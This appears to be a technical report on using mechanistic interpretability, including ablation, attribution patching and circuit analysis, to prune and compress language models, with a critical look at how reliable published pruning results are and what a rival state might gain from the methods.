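# Using interpretability to make language models cheaper, and what a rival state gains from the methods

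## What the techniques save and how they find it

Interpretability researchers look inside a trained neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. Developers design the training process that gives a language model its abilities, but even they can't explain most of the internal machinery that results. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that matters most here, researchers break a network into parts and work out what each part contributes.

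Much of the interest in interpretability comes from safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists monitoring, controlling and predicting AI systems among the field's goals. It also lists a more commercial goal, which is to make models faster to run. Knowledge of a model's insides could show engineers which steps of the computation they can skip without changing the final output. Engineers can use such knowledge to remove parts of a model, keep less of a long input in working memory, shorten the model's reasoning, train a smaller model in a skill of a larger one, or design the next model differently. These methods all aim for the same quality with less compute (processor time and memory).

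### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models follow a design called the transformer. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *KV Cache Sizing*, a technical guide from the storage company MinIO, estimates that a token covers about 0.75 English words, so 65,536 tokens come to roughly a 200-page book. The model predicts one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

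Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its dimensions. Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of applied interpretability, explains that this additive form makes the model easier to analyze because researchers can split its final prediction into contributions from individual parts.

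The attention block moves information between tokens. In this model, each layer has 32 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query *q* for the current token, and a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ for every token *j* so far. Each of these is a vector of 128 numbers. The score of token *j* is *q* · *k*ⱼ / √128. The head turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

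The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 4,096 numbers into 14,336 activations, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back down to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 entries is a neuron. Multiplying out the published dimensions gives about 5.6 billion weights in the MLPs and 1.3 billion in all the attention heads, out of a total of 8.03 billion.

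Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of "features", few of them active at once. A component can thus be a head, a neuron, a layer or a learned feature.

### The KV cache and grouped-query attention

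To process each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The software that runs the model stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token the model takes in or writes.

In the original transformer, each head has its own keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. If there are as many groups as heads, this is the original design. Using a single group gives an older scheme called multi-query attention, which has the smallest cache but can reduce quality. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B are in between, with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set of keys and values.

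When query heads share keys and values, deleting one head from a group of four does not shrink the cache, because the other three still use them.

### Where the running cost comes from

Running a language model requires memory to store its weights. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB, and the chip must read those weights from memory at every step.

Then there is arithmetic. Each weight costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or some 16 billion operations. Matching a new token against the earlier ones comes on top. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts this at

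4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

operations per token. For Llama 3.1 8B that is about 524,000 operations for each earlier token, so at a context of around 30,000 tokens the matching costs as much arithmetic as all the weights.

The cache has a similar formula:

2 × layers × heads × head size × context length / *g*

numbers, where *g* is the count of query heads that share one set of keys and values. Note that *g* divides the size of the cache and does nothing to the arithmetic, since every query head still does its own matching. For Llama 3.1 8B, with *g* = 4, the cache takes 131 KB per token. A 65,536-token prompt therefore fills about 8.6 GB, more than half the size of the model, and the chip reads all of it again for each token it writes. *Inference economics of language models* assumes a memory speed of 3.3 TB per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a price of 2 dollars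 an hour. On those figures, reading the cache alone takes 2.6 milliseconds per token and costs about $1.45 per million tokens written. Without grouped-query attention both numbers would be four times as high.

The fourth cost is the number of tokens the model writes, which multiplies the others. It is highest for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

These costs do not add up to a fixed price per token, because the bottleneck changes as the model runs. According to *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, a model processes many prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic limits its speed. When it writes, it produces one token at a time, and the limit is how fast the chip can read data from memory. Serving many users together spreads the work of reading the weights, but each user still needs a separate cache. *Computational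 Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) adds that the cost of a token also depends on batch size and where the cache is stored. A technique that halves the arithmetic may therefore save almost nothing if memory was the bottleneck, so a reported saving is hard to interpret without knowing which cost it refers to.

| Cost | Grows with | Techniques that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | Number of weights | Pruning; distillation into a smaller model |
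| Arithmetic per token | Weights in use; context length | Pruning; distillation; new architectures |
| Cache per token | Layers, key-value heads, context length | Keeping less cache for heads that need less; new attention designs |
| Tokens written | Length of reasoning and answer | Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour |

Some recent designs break the link between the rows. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights but uses only 3.4 billion per token, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), so it takes a lot of memory to store but needs little compute for its size. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, combines mixture-of-experts with latent attention, which projects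 inputs into a smaller space that all heads share, according to *LIMINAL* (2025). Its cache is about 60 KB per token, compared with 360 KB for Mistral Large 2, a French model. Savings measured on a plain transformer may not carry over to these models, because their designers have already removed some of the waste.

### Ablation, and one circuit in full

Researchers use ablation to learn what a component does: they switch it off and measure how much worse the model performs. The crude method is to set the component's output to zero. But later parts of the network may rely on the output's average value as a constant, in which case zeroing it causes damage unrelated to the component's function. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies from one input to the next.

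A circuit is the set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. Formally, the model is a graph *M* whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit *C* is a part of that graph, and its output on an input *x* is what the model produces when every node outside *C* is off. The circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as *M*.

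The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, tiny by present standards. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". A simple rule that produces this answer is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and print the one left.

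Wang and colleagues found the heads that do this by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's signal with the signal it gives on a sentence with three unrelated names. They then measured how far the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" fell. When a head caused a big fall, they looked for the earlier heads that feed into it, and repeated this back towards the input.

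The result is a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Near the end, three Name Mover heads copy a name into the output. Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) turn the Name Movers' attention away from John. They get their information from Duplicate Token heads, which detect that John has already occurred, and from Induction heads, which detect the same thing by a different route with the help of Previous Token heads. Two Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely; Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges the model's predictions. Eight Backup Name Movers do not normally copy Mary's name to the output, but they take over if the regular Name Movers are removed.

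Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all the Name Movers at once and the score gap shrank by only 5%. This is a problem for compressing models by ablation, because the test made the heads that normally perform the task look almost dispensable when other heads took over.

The 26 heads also cannot work as a small model on their own. The circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's score gap, but only with every MLP left running, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after its first layer. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete. The other 118 heads are unnecessary only for this kind of sentence. A head that adds nothing to the choice between Mary and John may matter for French or arithmetic.

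### Pruning, distillation and white-box access

Pruning removes weights or whole components from a trained model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, make the usual distinction between unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, and structured pruning, which removes entire neurons or heads. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero after pruning. Unstructured pruning leaves the matrices the same shape, so a chip that cannot skip zeros does as much computation as before. Structured pruning reduces computation by making the matrices smaller.

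Distillation trains a separate, small "student" model to reproduce what a large "teacher" model does, typically using text that the teacher generated.

Ordinary distillation needs only the teacher model's outputs. Most interpretability methods need white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activations. Zhang and colleagues compare six families of methods for locating the parts behind a behaviour, and all six require some of this access. Developers have it for their own models, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but customers who reach a model over the internet usually don't. A state that learns a pruning method could therefore apply it to its own models without seeing a foreign laboratory's weights, but to copy a circuit from a foreign model it would need access to that model's internals.

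### How this differs from ordinary compression

Compression was routine before interpretability contributed to it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call it a default step in deployment, often a black-box stage after training. The most common pruning rule deletes the smallest weights. Wanda, a standard method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical activation that reaches it. Grouped-query attention doesn't rely on interpretability either. To convert an existing model, Ainslie and colleagues averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads and trained the model a little further, without examining what any of the heads did.

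In interpretability-guided compression, researchers first work out what a head or neuron does, then use that to decide what to cut, keep or copy. For example, they keep the full cache for a head that retrieves facts from far back in a long document, but not for one that attends only to the last few words.

In practice, the border between interpretability and other methods is blurred. Zhang and colleagues treat ranking components by the size of their weights or activations as an interpretability method, and much of the work they list under efficient inference relies on such rankings, including work that skips layers whose output barely differs from their input. By that standard, Wanda would count too. But they also describe these rankings as a first-pass heuristic, since a large activation may be cancelled out in a later layer. Importance scores, which estimate how much a model's loss rises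 when a component is removed, fall somewhere in the middle. They estimate a causal effect, but computing them doesn't require any idea of what the component does.

A stricter test is whether the method depends on a finding about what some part of the model does. A good part of the efficiency work of recent years counts as applied interpretability under the looser test, but much less does under this one.

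Two questions matter for policy. The first is how mature the techniques are. The fair comparison is with ordinary compression at the same compute, since nobody has a reason to use a technique that only matches an existing method such as Wanda. The second is whether showing the techniques to a rival state would in effect give it more compute. The saving factor measures this. It is the compute a task needs before a technique is applied divided by the compute it needs afterwards, at equal quality. A saving factor of two on work the state already does is worth as much as a second set of the chips that do it, unless the state already had an equally good method.

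## Scoring which parts of a model matter

To decide what to prune, engineers rank a model's heads or neurons by importance. The most direct way to score each one is ablation. The score is easy to define, but it depends on which examples the engineer runs, which output words count, and the size of the components. A bad choice of any of these can produce a ranking that is close to random.

### The procedure

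The engineer first picks a calibration set, a small batch of example inputs similar to the work the pruned model will do. For *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 384 examples, 128 from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths word problems), StrategyQA (questions that need several facts combined) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). When they calibrated on a similar amount of Wikipedia text instead, the pruned models predicted ordinary text about as well but tended to do worse at maths and science, though the paper gives no figures for this.

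Next the engineer picks the target tokens, the ones on which to measure the damage. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 when the model is certain and right, 0.69 at even odds, and 2.3 at one chance in ten. For an example *x* with a set *T* of target tokens, the loss is the average

L(*x*) = −(1/|*T*|) × Σ ln *p*(*t*), summed over the tokens *t* in *T*.

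*T* could be the whole text, only the final answer, or only the reasoning that leads to it.

The engineer then ablates one component *h*, runs all *n* calibration examples again, and records the average rise in loss:

S(*h*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [L(*xᵢ* with *h* ablated) − L(*xᵢ*)], summed over the examples *i* = 1 to *n*.

A score of 0.69 means that removing the component halves the probability the model gives to the right continuation on a typical target token. A score near zero means the model does about as well without the component. Scores can also be negative, as one would expect for the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small, which make the right answer less likely.

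Repeating this for every component and sorting the results gives the ranking. Because a few examples can produce very large losses when a head is missing, Sheth and colleagues split the calibration set into three to five parts, scored each head on every part and took the median score.

Each score reflects the effect of removing one component while all the others still work, so a head with a backup, like the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, can score low. Scoring pairs would catch some of these cases, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. Some rankings don't use the model's loss at all. For example, engineers identify retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in a long input, by checking where each head attends.

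### What exact scores cost

An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Exact ablation turns off one head at a time and runs every calibration example through the model. With 384 examples, that takes 1,024 × 384 = 393,216 forward passes, plus 384 with all heads on for the baseline.

Anyone with one good chip can compute exact scores for heads. If each example is 300 tokens long, the passes process 118 million tokens, at about 16 billion operations per token. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At a third of that speed, the job takes a little over an hour and a half and costs about 3 dollars at a rental price of 2 dollars an hour. The cost rises in proportion to the length of the examples.

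The same model has 458,752 neurons, so the same procedure would take 176 million passes, or about a month on one chip. Finding which neurons matter at which positions in the text means testing far more candidates. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022.

### The gradient shortcut

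Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. Let *a* be a component's normal output and *a*′ the replacement, which may be its average output or its output on a contrasting input. Exact patching runs the model with *a*′ in place and computes L(*a*′) − L(*a*). Attribution patching instead uses the gradient ∂L/∂*a*, which describes how fast the loss changes as *a* changes slightly, and estimates

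L(*a*′) − L(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂L/∂*a*.

One backward pass, which runs the computation in reverse, gives this gradient for every component. According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass per example, regardless of the number of components.

| Unit | Number in an 8B Llama model | Exact passes, 384 examples | Passes with the shortcut |
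|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 393,216 | 1,152 |
| Neurons | 458,752 | 176 million | 1,152 |
| Learned features | 1 million, for illustration | 384 million | 1,152, after training the feature dictionary |

The formula loses accuracy because it treats the loss as a straight line between *a* and *a*′. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which this makes an important component look useless. In the first, a head puts, say, 99.9% of its attention on one token. A slight change to its query hardly moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the query altogether might send the attention somewhere else. They fix this by recomputing the attention proportions exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less than two extra forward passes. The second occurs when a component helps through one route and hurts through another.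 The two effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can wipe out the estimate. To reduce this problem, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the results, which takes one more backward pass per layer. Missing a component leaves a gap in the explanation of a circuit, but it is worse in pruning, because the component gets removed.

Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects was 20% of the range of true effects on the task of choosing between Mary and John, and 53% on recalling facts. In GPT-2, a Duplicate Token head ranked 7th under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching.

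Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends in response to the change, and they add a correction for this curvature:

½ (*a*′ − *a*)ᵀ H (*a*′ − *a*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction cut the error on the Mary-and-John task from 20% to 8%, or to 3.5% when they applied it in five small steps. On factual recall the error only fell from 53% to 49%. The correction also costs two backward passes per head per prompt, by their own count. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head per prompt and has no approximation error, so it is hard to see why anyone scoring heads would choose the correction.

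The shortcut works better as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank all components with it and then check the top candidates exactly. They also patch random groups of the remaining components together to find out what the filter missed. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the errors that such checks reveal to correct other estimates. Within one prompt, many components' errors are in the same direction, so the median error of a small sample can be used to correct the rest. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same compute on checking the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to recur across prompts. A correction learned from earlier prompts cut the error of average scores by 75 to 79% on factual completion, but they project that it takes up to a few thousand prompts to save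 compute overall. Someone pruning a model with 384 examples would probably do better to run the exact ablations.

### Learned features as the unit

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds take extra work to score, though they might seem a better unit. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that researchers must first train the autoencoders layer by layer, as separate modules on a frozen model.

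Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLP computation with features that write into later layers. They scored each feature with a version of attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the feature's activation by the vector it writes and by the gradient where that vector arrives. They then kept only the top-scoring features and measured how much the output differed from the original model's.

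On Llama 3.2 1B and the Mary-and-John task, patching features one at a time did about as well as the gradient score when 50 features were kept. With 200 features, the gradient score's result improved by about a third, while one-at-a-time patching barely improved. Chen and colleagues argue that features which look weak alone can matter in combination. They measure this as the effect of a pair minus the effects of its two members. When they gave a bonus to features that combined well with those already chosen, 50 features did about as well as 75 had with the baseline methods, which leaves a third fewer features to describe. Even 200 features recovered only 43% of the original score gap between the two names.

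A more basic problem for pruning is that switching off a feature doesn't free any weights for deletion. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, and the weights that produce it also help produce other features. Feature scores can help researchers understand or steer a model, but pruning has to remove heads, neurons, layers or weights.

### Answer tokens or reasoning tokens

An engineer pruning a model that reasons before it answers might measure the loss on the final answer, since the benchmark checks that answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested this choice on four small models. Two are Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights that learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The other two are ordinary Qwen2.5 instruction-following models of the same sizes.

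Mishra scored every head by mean ablation, using 128 correct GSM8K solutions that the model itself had written. The experiment compared three targets: the reasoning tokens, the answer tokens with the reasoning still in the context, and the answer tokens with the reasoning removed. Mishra then cut the lowest-ranked heads and tested the models on unseen GSM8K problems.

Accuracy held up at first as Mishra removed attention heads, then collapsed. To compare the models fairly, Mishra measured each one after removing just enough heads for its accuracy to fall to half, which was only 12 to 15% of the total. The differences below are accuracy under the reasoning-token ranking minus accuracy under the answer-token ranking, with the reasoning in context for both.

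| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before pruning | Cost of scoring answer tokens | 95% interval | Calibration draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

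Both 1.5B models did far worse with the answer-token ranking in all five calibration draws. The 7B experiments were too small to be conclusive. On the distilled 7B model, the answer-token ranking did 7 points better in the first draw, 23 points worse in the second and 19 points better in the third.

Mishra's explanation is that the reasoning already contains the answer, so when the model reaches the answer tokens it only has to copy a number from a few lines earlier. It does this with a probability above 99.6% in all four models. The loss is so close to zero that removing most heads does not change it, which leaves almost nothing to rank them by. In the two distilled models, a single head accounted for at least 97% of the measured importance. The ranking protects that head and orders the others more or less arbitrarily.

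I find one of the controls harder to fit into this account.

Another ranking used the answer tokens with the reasoning removed, where the loss was 1.2 to 1.7 higher and so left plenty to measure. On the 1.5B models it did as badly as the ranking with near-zero loss, with drops of 27.6 and 35.9 points, so near-zero loss can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the model does most of its computation while it writes the reasoning, and a score that skips those tokens misses the heads involved. Mishra also concludes that the gain comes from scoring the reasoning.

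Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is the usual measure of damage from pruning, but it can miss a large drop in accuracy. On Qwen2.5 7B, pruning by the answer-token ranking gave a slightly lower loss on the reasoning text than pruning by the reasoning-token ranking, but its accuracy was 20 points lower.

The 27.6 and 32.2 points measure the loss from a mistake, not an improvement over existing methods. Mishra checked the two closest published pruning methods, including one by Sheth and colleagues, and found that neither scores the final answer in this way. A laboratory that already calibrates on reasoning text would gain nothing from the finding.

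### How small a component can be

Mishra also tried to score each of the 250,880 neurons in the distilled 1.5B model. The median effect of removing one was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone can cause. To test whether the ranking was reliable, Mishra computed it separately on two halves of the calibration data and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100, and above 0.8 for larger groups.

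Adding up individual neurons' scores does not reliably estimate the effect of removing them together. Mishra took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each group with the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases, but the sum was negative in every one. Mishra interprets this as individual effects cancelling. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for noise, since each measurement is smaller than the rounding error, and a small bias repeated 100 times could produce the same pattern. A head is large enough to avoid the problem, because it writes 128 numbers per token into the residual stream's projection.

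Li and Subramani found a similar split with different methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covered six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples, they listed the top-scoring 10% of components, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the lists. This shared set covered a median of 89% of each example's list when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, but 4% when they were neurons.

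### Is there a separate set of reasoning parts?

If some heads served only reasoning, an engineer could protect them and cut more elsewhere. Mishra looked for them by subtracting each head's importance on matched text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by plain importance no more than two versions of the new ranking, each computed on half of the data, differed from each other. Removing the top 1% of neurons by the "reasoning-specific" score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, while removing the top 1% by plain importance raised it by 0.70. Removing the top 5% or 10% by plain importance also raised the loss more.

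The likely reason is that the parts that matter most for reasoning also matter for most other text. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they share and leaves mostly noise.

Li and Subramani's results agree with Mishra's for heads and MLP blocks. Removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. For neurons, the difference was 29 points. This need not contradict Mishra, because Li and Subramani compared quite different tasks, such as addition and science questions, and a narrow task may well have neurons of its own even if reasoning in general does not. But the neurons they identified varied so much from one example to the next that they would make a poor basis for a fixed pruning list.

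Mishra's study has a single author, uses one maths benchmark, and covers models far smaller than those at the frontier. The neuron and specificity results come from one model family. Before the experiment, Mishra registered a prediction that the ranking would do more harm the more the answer-token scores concentrated on one head. Across the four models, the opposite held (a rank correlation of −0.80). Mishra calls the question unresolved, because two of the four results were too noisy to use and the experiment could not separate the effect of concentration from that of model size. The answer-token failure at 1.5B is the most solid pruning result, because it appeared in both models and in every draw.

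### How to judge a ranking

The test that takes the least compute is split-half agreement, which means scoring every component on two separate halves of the calibration set and comparing the rankings. Mishra used a correlation of 0.7 as the threshold. Even when the correlation over all the heads is high, the rankings can disagree at the bottom, where hundreds of heads have scores near zero and a little noise reorders them. Pruning removes those heads, so engineers should also compare the two lists of heads they would cut.

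The Jaccard index measures that overlap by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew new calibration sets at random from the original one, with repeats, and traced a circuit from each. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which for two lists of 100 heads would mean about 72 in common. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 such draws. They studied connections between components, in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-weight Llama models, so the threshold may not transfer directly to lists of heads.

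The final accuracy figure also needs to be averaged over several draws of calibration examples. In Mishra's experiments, the choice of calibration examples caused more variation than the choice of test questions. On the 7B models, the measured accuracy loss had a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points across draws. The average of three draws then has a standard error of 10 to 12 points, so even a 20-point difference could be luck. Halving that error takes four times as many draws.

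None of these checks shows whether the target tokens were right. In the distilled 1.5B model, the answer-token score identified the same dominant head in all five calibration draws, but pruning by that ranking still did far worse than pruning by the reasoning-token ranking. For a model that reasons before it answers, the target should include the reasoning tokens, and the test should be whether the pruned model still solves the problems.

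## Pruning by importance score and checking the damage

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found that removing 38 of the 48 attention heads from the part of an English–Russian translation model that reads the source text lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality that runs to 100, by only 0.15 points. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, 2019) found that other trained language models also kept most of their performance after losing a large share of their heads, and that some layers could be reduced to one head.

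A more recent method also ranks heads, but it uses the scores to choose which individual weights, anywhere in the model, to set to zero instead of deleting heads.

### From head scores to zeroed weights

Sheth and colleagues call the method Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP). It involves no further training. The engineer goes through four steps:

1. Mask each head in turn and record how much the loss rises on the calibration set. The mask zeroes the head's output just before the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, so the head's own attention pattern doesn't change.
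2. Convert each head's score S(*h*) into a factor between 1 and 10: I(*h*) = 1 + 9 × (S(*h*) − Sₘᵢₙ) / (Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ), where Sₘᵢₙ and Sₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest scores of any head in the model.
3. Give each weight a score, which is its absolute size times a factor. A weight in an attention matrix takes the factor of its head. A weight in an MLP takes the average factor of the heads in the same layer.
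4. Rank all these weights together and search for the threshold at which zeroing everything below it gives the target sparsity, to within 0.01%.

Suppose the head scores run from −0.05 to 2.00 and are rescaled to factors from 1 to 10. A head that scores 0.10 gets a factor of 1.66. A weight of size 0.02 then scores 0.2 in the best head and 0.033 in the lower-scoring one, where it is far more likely to fall below the threshold. Sheth and colleagues chose the range of 1 to 10 as a rule of thumb.

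The highest and lowest head scores set the scale, so one extreme score pushes the factors of all the other heads towards 1. In both models that Sheth and colleagues pruned, fewer than 20% of heads had high scores. For most heads, CAP therefore comes close to ranking weights by size alone.

CAP's handling of MLPs is a bigger weakness. MLPs hold about four fifths of the weights in the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but CAP never measures what they do. It treats an MLP as important if the attention heads in the same layer are. In Llama 3, the heads in layers 15 to 27 mostly scored near zero, so the MLPs in those layers get low factors and lose more of their weights, whether or not they are important.

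### CAP against Wanda

Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size times their input activation, on the instruction-following versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each pair in the table lists Wanda first and CAP second. The first three measures are percentages of correct answers, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Sparsity | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
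|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 8.4 / 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.7 / 9.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 8.5 / 30.1 | 55.6 / 428.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 46.4 / 45.7 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 34.0 / 34.2 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
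| Mistral-7B | 20% | 43.6 / 44.4 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 11.5 / 27.3 | 49.5 / 53.0 | 44.7 / 52.6 | 9.8 / 10.5 |

At 10% and 20% sparsity, CAP scores higher in 9 of the 12 comparisons. All six differences on Mistral are 1.5 points or less, though, so the case for CAP at these levels depends on the Llama results. Its largest gain on Llama is on ARC-Challenge at 20% sparsity, where it scores 70.8 against 43.9. At the same sparsity, it scores lower than Wanda on GSM8K, 65.4 against 72.1.

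Both methods also perform well below the dense Llama model. With a tenth of the weights removed, CAP loses 8 points on GSM8K and 7 on ARC-Challenge. A saving factor compares models of equal quality, and neither method preserves quality here. Scattered zeros also may not make a chip run any faster.

The scores do not fall steadily as sparsity rises. Llama's GSM8K score drops from 79.5 to 59.5 when Wanda removes 10% of the weights, then climbs back to 72.1 at 20%. Mistral pruned with CAP scores 34.2 on ARC-Challenge at 10% sparsity but 52.6 at 50%, close to the dense model's 55.2. Removing more weights probably did not restore Mistral's knowledge of science.

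Answer format probably explains part of this. The prompts ask for the answer on the last line in a fixed form, and the scoring program reads only that line. At 50% sparsity, the Llama model pruned with CAP scores 6.9% on StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no and guessing would get about 50%. A score that far below chance means the model is mostly failing to write its answer in the required form. Sheth and colleagues suggest the same cause for CAP's loss on GSM8K at 20% sparsity.

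Another possible cause is a change in the test questions, whose number the paper never states. The results caption gives 128 samples per task, but this must be the calibration set, because CAP scored 0.5% on GSM8K and the lowest score above zero with 128 test questions would be 0.8%. All six Llama scores on GSM8K and StrategyQA at 0% and 10% sparsity end in .0 or .5, as they would with 200 questions, whereas the GSM8K scores of 72.1 and 65.4 at 20% cannot come from 200 questions. Six such endings in a row would occur by chance about once in 15,000, although a pattern found by looking for patterns deserves less weight than that. If the rows do use different sets of questions, the rise from 10% to 20% may mean nothing.

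With 200 questions per test, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be around 4.6 points. CAP's 6.7-point loss on GSM8K could therefore be luck, but its 26.9-point lead on ARC-Challenge is too large for that. The choice of calibration examples also adds noise. Sheth and colleagues drew theirs with one random seed, and in Mishra's experiments on 7-billion-weight models, accuracy varied widely from one draw to the next. Mishra measured this where accuracy was halfway to collapse and most volatile, so the noise at 20% sparsity is probably smaller, but we can't tell from the CAP results.

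### How strong was the baseline?

Wanda may have been weaker in this comparison than it should be. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, also applied it to Llama-3-8B at 50% sparsity. Both teams measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and their dense models had almost the same perplexity, 6.13 and 6.23. Pruning with Wanda raised perplexity to 9.86 in the test by Hatefi and colleagues, but to 55.6 in the one by Sheth and colleagues, who report 8.37 even at 10% sparsity.

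The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which might account for the gap. Hatefi and colleagues used the base model instead of the instruction-following one and calibrated on web text instead of reasoning problems. They also removed the same share of weights from every row of every matrix, as Wanda normally does. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, found that ranking weights within each row consistently beat ranking them within whole layers on two model families, OPT and BLOOM. Sheth and colleagues don't explain how they ranked Wanda's scores. CAP's lead on Llama is provisional until someone reruns the comparison with a well-tuned Wanda.

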